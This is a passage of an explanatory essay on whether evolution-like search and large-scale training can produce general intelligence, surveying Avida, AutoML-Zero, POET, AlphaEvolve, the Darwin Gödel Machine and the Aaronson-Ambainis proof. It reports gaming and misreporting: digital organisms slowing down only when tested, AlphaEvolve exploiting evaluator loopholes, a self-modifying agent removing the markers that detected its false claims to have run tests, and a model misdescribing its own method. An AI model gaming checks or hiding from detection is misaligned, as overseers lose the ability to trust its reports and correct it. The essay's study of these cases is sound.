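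No particular step was essential. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each simpler function and for each pair of them, which made 36 environments, and EQU evolved at least once in every one. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Some of the genetic changes that led to EQU were harmful. In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th change in its line of descent. Of these changes, 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The 110th disabled NAND and more than halved the organism's rate of reproduction, and the 111th produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the 110th change, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this path.

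The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. All but one of those 35 were in place before EQU appeared, and 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so they did not all have to arise together by luck. A complex ability can therefore evolve gradually even if it depends on every one of its parts.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made success too easy by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. That is a good defence of Darwin, but it means the experiment shows only that selection can produce a complex function without anyone specifying the route if useful intermediate steps exist. Avida can't show whether such steps lead to general intelligence, and the abilities of other animals are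 better evidence about that.

### Evolving programs that learn

An Avida organism that performs EQU inherits the ability, but general intelligence requires learning. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that learn. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to adjust the memory using the right answer. In the main experiments, all three parts started empty. The search filled them with basic operations, mostly ones that people learn by the end of high school. The researchers left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The search repeatedly picked a few candidates at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest member of the population.

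Real and colleagues tested whether evolution helped by comparing it with random guessing in a simplified version of the search. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. For relationships that were not straight lines, random guessing found no such programs.

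The researchers then used small neural networks with random parameters to produce data for the programs to learn from. When all the data came from one network, evolution copied that network's parameters into the program. When the data came from 100 different networks, no fixed set of parameters would work for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the parameters by gradient descent. The program used backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each layer contributed to an error.

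This is probably the most suggestive result for general intelligence, because increasing the variety of tasks changed the goal of the search from an answer to a program that learns. However, the researchers helped the search a lot by limiting the operations to those such a network uses and fixing the length of each part of the program.

They removed these restrictions for a more realistic task, telling apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer neural network designed by people. After tuning, the best program correctly classified 84.1 per cent of new photographs, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network and 77.7 per cent for a simpler standard method. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, such as adding random noise to the input.

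Evolution also adapted programs to their circumstances. Of 30 runs that started from a working network and had very few training examples, 8 evolved a way of adding noise, which helps prevent memorisation. None of the 30 control runs with ten times as many examples did.

The improvement over hand-designed methods was small, considering the effort. At the speeds the researchers report, five days on 10,000 processor cores is enough to try something like ten trillion programs. The program format also limited what evolution could find. Programs had no loops, so the search had to discover each layer of a network separately, and they couldn't express convolutional networks.

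### Tasks that evolve with the learner

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also evolves the tasks, which people chose in AutoML-Zero. A small neural network controls a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. The system starts with one walker on flat ground. It makes altered copies of its courses, with higher stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, which improves through training. From time to time, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker with a copy of another that does better there.

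These transfers can help in unexpected ways. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349 points, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

Wang and colleagues used the same training method to train new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had solved. A score of 230 counted as success. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these ones learned to move forward and then stop in front of anything dangerous.

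The researchers also tried starting on flat ground and gradually making the course more like the target, with as much computation as POET used. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the harder ones. POET solved none of the hardest group when the researchers switched off the transfers.

The comparison gave POET an advantage because it used only courses that POET had already solved. POET cannot be relied on to solve a particular course chosen in advance. Even so, the experiment shows that the best preparation for a hard task may be a different task that nobody would have thought to train on.

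### Beating the test

The walkers that stopped before each obstacle collected points without the skill the points were meant to measure. Searches often find shortcuts like this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains dozens of stories about such surprises from people who run evolution experiments on computers.

One of the stories comes from Charles Ofria, a co-author of the Avida study, who wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

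Ofria then gave organisms the same random inputs in the test that they met in normal life. Some organisms responded by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a reasonable chance of seeming slow during the test and being fast afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

Ofria could see that something was wrong because copying speed is easy to measure. Someone selecting for general intelligence would have no such independent check, which is why Bostrom worried in 1997 about a search scored by an IQ test.

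### Evolution without a score

Nature has no scoring rule to exploit, and it has kept producing new and more complex forms for billions of years. Researchers on open-ended evolution want to reproduce both features. Thomas Ray's Tierra, the program that Hal Finney imagined running on an immensely fast computer, was an early attempt. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), a single self-copying program in Tierra produced descendants that included parasites and organisms that helped one another, but Ray had written that first program himself.

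Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without an ancestor, using 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were commands, for actions such as moving along the string, copying a character or repeating a step. The computer joined two strings end to end and ran them as a single program, which could overwrite any part of itself. It then separated the two halves, returned them to the pool and did the same with other pairs, without scoring any of the programs.

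In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself onto its partner took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. In 1,000 comparison runs of only 128 rounds each, this happened three times, so the starting strings rarely contained a successful self-copier. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

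*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, undermines that conclusion. The original experiment could detect a self-copying program only after it had taken over. The new one, which mostly used a variant of the same language, tested each program directly by running it beside random strings for five generations and checking how much of it survived.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
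|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random characters, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random characters, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between matching positions in the two strings. Programs that rewrote one another found a self-copier about six times faster than plain guessing, but guessing with well-chosen characters was about 50 times faster still. The researchers chose those characters knowing what a self-copier needs, which gave the guessing a useful inductive bias. Interaction between programs was needed only for a self-copier to spread.

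So selection can begin without a fitness function, but the first self-copier has to arise by chance, and whether it does depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language with a single command. The shortest self-copier they could write in it had 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version, and no self-copier appeared on its own in billions of program runs.

In another experiment, which simulated a real processor, early self-copiers gave way to more robust ones that used the processor's command for copying whole blocks of memory. These programs were better at copying themselves, but nothing in their world rewarded solving other problems. Removing the score prevents cheating but also removes the experimenter's main way of encouraging intelligence.

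### Why progress stops

Artificial evolution tends to level off even when the evolved programs don't exploit loopholes. POET stopped producing meaningfully new obstacle courses after about 20,000 rounds, because a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, described every possible course.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced those numbers with a small evolving network that could generate ground of any shape. They also needed to recognise new kinds of challenge without listing the kinds in advance, so they checked whether a course changed the walkers' ranking. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

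To measure progress, they counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system later solved. This count rose almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues expect that it would eventually stop rising here too, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many obstacles. They think the method could continue indefinitely in a richer world, but nobody has yet built one that would test this.

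Some of the limits may come from how the programs vary. Living things can combine useful genes from different lineages through sex, and bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Knierim and colleagues had hoped that programs would similarly build larger useful pieces from smaller ones by copying parts of one another. When they blocked most of this assembly, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. They now doubt that this kind of interaction is a good model of what sex does, and consider finding a better one an open problem.

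In all these experiments, people also decided what could evolve. Avida's designers chose the nine functions, and AutoML-Zero's divided every program into three parts. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that even in *Computational Life*, programs can rewrite one another but not the interpreter that runs them. Natural selection also works within fixed laws of physics, so fixed rules can't be the whole problem. But on Earth, each new species creates opportunities for others.

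Selection can build complex functions step by step, as Avida shows most clearly, but none of these experiments has evolved general intelligence from scratch. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because the experiments were tiny. Even AutoML-Zero's five-day run used about twenty orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for natural evolution. Some newer systems get much further by using language models to propose changes to the programs, but they start with a great deal of human knowledge.

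## What large-scale training and search have produced

The searches that AI companies run to train their systems are far larger than any experiment in evolving programs. They also usually start from random numbers, but most of them use an enormous amount of text that people wrote. These searches have produced systems with very broad abilities that nobody knows how to program by hand. Whether this supports the argument from evolution depends on how much the search contributed and how much people did.

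### Searching for a language model

Gradient descent does most of the searching. A language model starts with random parameters, so at first it treats every word as about equally likely to come next. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the loss starts at about ln 50,000, or 10.8. If training raises *p* to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6.

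In 2024 Meta published unusually full details of one such search, for its model Llama 3.1. Gradient descent set the model's 405 billion parameters in about a million steps, using 15.6 trillion words and pieces of words. Meta's engineers chose the text, the loss, the size of the steps and the layout of the network, which has 126 layers. To choose the model's size, they trained many small models, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to their full computing budget, which gave an estimate of about 400 billion parameters.

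Researchers also search by trying designs and keeping the ones that work. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tested several variants of one component of the standard network and found some that beat the usual version. He offered no explanation for why they worked and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Meta used one of these variants in Llama.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, which favours whatever succeeds. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version, which it used to train a model called R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to each mathematics problem, and a program gives an answer 1 point if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

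(its points − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and gradient descent makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. R1-Zero's success rate on problems from a 2024 American competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model also began to write much longer answers and to go back over its earlier steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

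If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. The Avida populations rewarded only for the hardest function had the same problem. R1-Zero could improve because it had already learned from human text and sometimes got the answer right.

### What nobody designed

People write the training code and choose the data and rewards, but they don't write the methods the trained network uses. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal patterns estimated the size of the answer, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

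No programmer chose this method, and the model's explanation of it was wrong. The researchers had to find it by experiment, as a biologist would. Researchers can find the methods behind small pieces of a model's behaviour this way, but nobody can yet do so for a whole model.

### Learning Go without human examples

Training doesn't always need human examples. The original AlphaGo was trained on the games of strong human players before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned the board game by playing against itself.

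For any position, its neural network gave each possible move a probability, *p*, and made a forecast, *v*, of who would win. A look-ahead program used these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations before each move. The moves it favoured after looking ahead were usually better than the network's first guesses, so they could serve as lessons. Leaving out a small technical term, gradient descent reduced

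(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

where *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π is the share of the look-ahead that went to each move. The first part improves the forecasts and the second makes the network's guesses more like the results of looking ahead. A better network then makes the next look-ahead better, and so on.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was playing better within a day.

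Go suits this method well because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. The search started without human games, but the designers supplied the rules, the look-ahead program and the layout of the network.

Self-play can also leave unexpected weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that had also learned mainly from self-play. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. It exploited a flaw in KataGo, which often misjudged whether a large ring of its own stones was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had rarely or never faced this attack in training, so training had not corrected the weakness.

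### AlphaEvolve

AlphaGo Zero's search produced a player of one game. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system of that name searches for computer programs, so people can use it on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates.
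2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models read the prompt and write altered versions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the high scorers, taking care to keep some variety, and goes back to step 2.

This is artificial evolution in which a language model's training informs the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of model matters. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

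The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The school method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

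Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be large tables. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, the method is applied at five nested levels, which takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10 per cent fewer. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a version of the method that needs only ordinary fractions. It also mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first.

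AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to evolve a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent, and that program found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 complex matrices. One search therefore produced another, roughly as natural selection produced animals that learn.

The evaluator is the main weakness of this kind of search, as it was with Charles Ofria's digital organisms. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited loopholes in the evaluators. For example, an evaluator might check whether a curve stays above zero only at certain points, so a curve that dips below zero between those points would pass.

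AlphaEvolve has also slightly improved the process that produces the language models it uses, Google's Gemini. It sped up one calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the models' training time by 1 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers have also built one of the system's circuit designs into the next generation of Google's AI chips.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

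*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied evolution to programs that write code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change to its own code and tests whether it helped.

The system started with one coding agent, a language model with ordinary code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the altered agent and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

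After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the scores had risen on two sets of programming tasks:

| | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Many of the changes would seem sensible to a human programmer. The first agent could view or replace only whole files, but its descendants could work with a few lines at a time. They also made several attempts at a task and picked the best one.

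Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding didn't feed back into the search, and progress soon slowed. In the other, they kept no archive and built each new agent from the latest working one, so a bad change held back everything after it. The successful line of descent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much like the harmful mutations in Avida that later turned out to be useful.

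The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system had not used during the search. With it, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the search had found better ways to use language models, not just tricks suited to one.

But the search improved only the tools and working methods around a language model that was already intelligent and never changed. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the research, also reported that the system had cheated. Researchers had asked it to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have run tests, and one of its solutions was to remove the markers they used to detect such claims.

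### A proof and its checker

In November 2026, a search by AI agents settled a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson had raised in 2008 and later published with Andris Ambainis. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes the system, built at the startup Physical Superintelligence. Many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another.

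The conjecture is about functions that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change in that number when the bit flips. If we write the function as a sum of products of bits, its degree, *d*, is the largest number of bits in any one product. The theorem says that if the function's variance is at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least

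(ε/*d*)⁷

no matter how many bits there are. For example, no single bit matters much to the average of a million bits, but that average is almost always close to a half, so its variance is tiny too. A majority vote among a million bits is as variable as a coin toss, and each vote still has little influence, but the function has a very high degree. The theorem says that a function can't have a low degree and a large variance unless some bit matters.

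Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum algorithm on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit. For yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can therefore use exponentially fewer readings only if the inputs have some special structure.

The agents wrote their first complete proof on the third day. It gave an exponent of 22, which they later reduced to 11 and then to 7. A smaller exponent makes a stronger theorem. A program called Lean checked all three versions.

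In Lean, a proof is code in which every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A small core program checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. A search can use this result as its score, so nobody has to read the failed attempts. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

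A pass-or-fail check doesn't measure partial progress. Mathematicians deal with this by proving smaller results first, and the agents did the same. In Turturean's timeline, they proposed one of the main inequalities first but could prove it only after two results they thought of later. Turturean describes Lean checking finished proofs, while the agents themselves tested ideas along the way. Once they had a valid proof, they could use the exponent as a finer measure of improvement.

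Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the definitions. Blanc and colleagues also worked through the argument and wrote a shorter version of it. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it. People can study this proof line by line, which they can't do with the network that found it.

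### Automating the whole search

In all these cases, people set up the search. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed automating the setup too. Clune, a computer scientist who helped create POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, contrasted two ways to reach general AI. On the "manual" path, researchers invent the parts of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. An "AI-generating algorithm" would start from something simple and find for itself the layout of its networks, how they learn, and the environments they learn in.

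Clune argues that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. For decades, researchers wrote detectors for edges and textures in photographs by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned such features from data did better. Clune also argues that this is the only approach "that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced human minds. It worked once, but because of the observation selection effect, we don't know how often it would. Clune acknowledges that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation.

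By 2026 researchers had tried all three parts separately. AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms, and POET evolved environments. The Darwin Gödel Machine has several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as judging an agent partly by the success of its descendants.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another limitation, which is that the Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed, human-written code to determine how each agent decided what to improve. That worked because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at poetry. A hyperagent can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. Hyperagents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then better at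 producing programs to grade olympiad mathematics, so they had learned something about how to improve. But the language models were still frozen, and people had chosen the tests. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown improvement that speeds itself up.

Investors have funded the idea. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported in May 2026 that the company had not yet published any technical results.

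Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would probably reach general AI before the manual path did, though he was very uncertain. Development has not quite followed either path. People designed the networks and learning rules of the leading systems, which learn from human text instead of from environments that an algorithm invented. But nobody built these systems' abilities separately and then combined them, as the manual path would have done.

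### Does human text do the work?

*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, points out that AI developers have got this far without much understanding of intelligence. They used theories of calculus, statistics and computing, but had no theory of what makes a mind intelligent.

A common objection is that the training text already contains the products of evolved minds. In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compared large AI models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and argued that we should not think of the models as intelligent agents. On this view, gradient descent copies existing intelligence rather than creating it.

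There is good evidence that human-written text matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with, and R1-Zero got them by starting from a model trained on such text. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture also drew on published work. Before proposing any of the main steps, the agents found two earlier results, one by David Reimer and one by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth, and began looking for a version that would suit their problem.

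But access to those papers was not enough to prove the conjecture, since the mathematicians who had read them had not managed it in 18 years. Blanc and colleagues know of no earlier proof of one of the central inequalities, even in a simpler form than the agents needed. The result also doesn't fit van Rooij and colleagues' description of current systems as "decoys" that only look capable in casual tests, because Lean checks proofs very strictly. AlphaGo Zero is evidence that, in Go at least, a search can do better without human examples than with them.

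Exposure to human language isn't enough by itself. Chimpanzees raised in human homes heard people talk every day and never learned to hold a conversation. Children learn to converse partly because of the brains they inherit. A language model starts with random parameters, so training has to make up for the lack of an inherited brain. This may be one reason it needs so much text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and Llama 3.1 learned from more than 100,000 times as many.

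The objection therefore shows that language models can't be treated as a rerun of evolution, which had no earlier minds to learn from, but it doesn't show that they merely copy. The search produced models that learn from human text and apply what they learn to new problems, without anyone having to know how they do it.

### What the engineers supplied

Another objection is that engineers provided the crucial designs. Clune lists more than fifty building blocks that researchers had invented by 2019, including convolution and attention, and calls the list very partial. Expert users also still make a big difference to AlphaEvolve's results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before the system produced valid solutions.

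In one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for the smallest possible set of points with a certain property in a *q* × *q* grid. Without hints, it found sets that left out a number of points growing roughly as *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, which is far more for large grids, but not how to do it. With this hint, it soon found sets nearly that good and eventually matched the figure.

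Better algorithms also save computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. However, they found that growth in computation had contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in language models.

Search can also find some of the designs. AutoML-Zero rediscovered several standard techniques. Clune notes that in 2019 the best network for classifying ImageNet photographs had a layout found by an algorithm. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading hand-built open-source agent.

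Engineers' contributions are therefore a good reason not to call modern AI the product of unguided search, but a weaker reason to think that it required a theory of intelligence. Attention began as a way to help translation programs match words in two languages, and Shazeer could not explain why his variants succeeded. Engineers found much of what they contributed by trial and error, although they already had human intelligence to guide them.

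### Intelligence without survival needs

The philosopher Oisin Deery argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that a species' survival needs most fundamentally shape its intelligence, and that we ought to measure its intelligence by those needs. Evolution does not shape artificial systems this way, so engineers would have to provide an equivalent, and Deery thinks it is unclear how they could. Deery concludes that we can't currently develop systems that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

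Systems do not seem to need survival pressure to solve hard problems. Only the result of each game shaped AlphaGo Zero's play, and neither it nor the agents that proved the conjecture had survival needs. Survival pressure is also not enough, since the self-copying programs in *Computational Life* competed to persist but became better only at copying themselves. The successful searches all used a score that was hard or impossible to raise without solving problems.

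Deery's conclusion about the kind of intelligence may well be true, though. An animal has to find food, avoid danger and cope with injury using the same brain, so selection penalizes a serious gap in any of these abilities, whereas training penalizes only the gaps that affect the score. That would help to explain why KataGo could play better than any human and still lose to a simple trick, and why AI systems have such uneven abilities. But it predicts a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, not a low limit on what artificial systems can do.

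### What researchers expected in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Seventy-six per cent said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

AI has since improved much faster than one would expect from that answer. Systems have nearly mastered the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and become far better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Georgiev and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. A year later, a different system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

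This doesn't strictly refute the 76 per cent, because developers did more than make the same models bigger: they also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and set many copies of a model to work together. Whether those count as "current approaches" is partly a matter of definition. Neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning were all in use well before the survey, so the progress did not require a completely new method. The best system still fails at more than half of the freelance projects, so the minority who expected scaling to be enough have not yet been proved right either.
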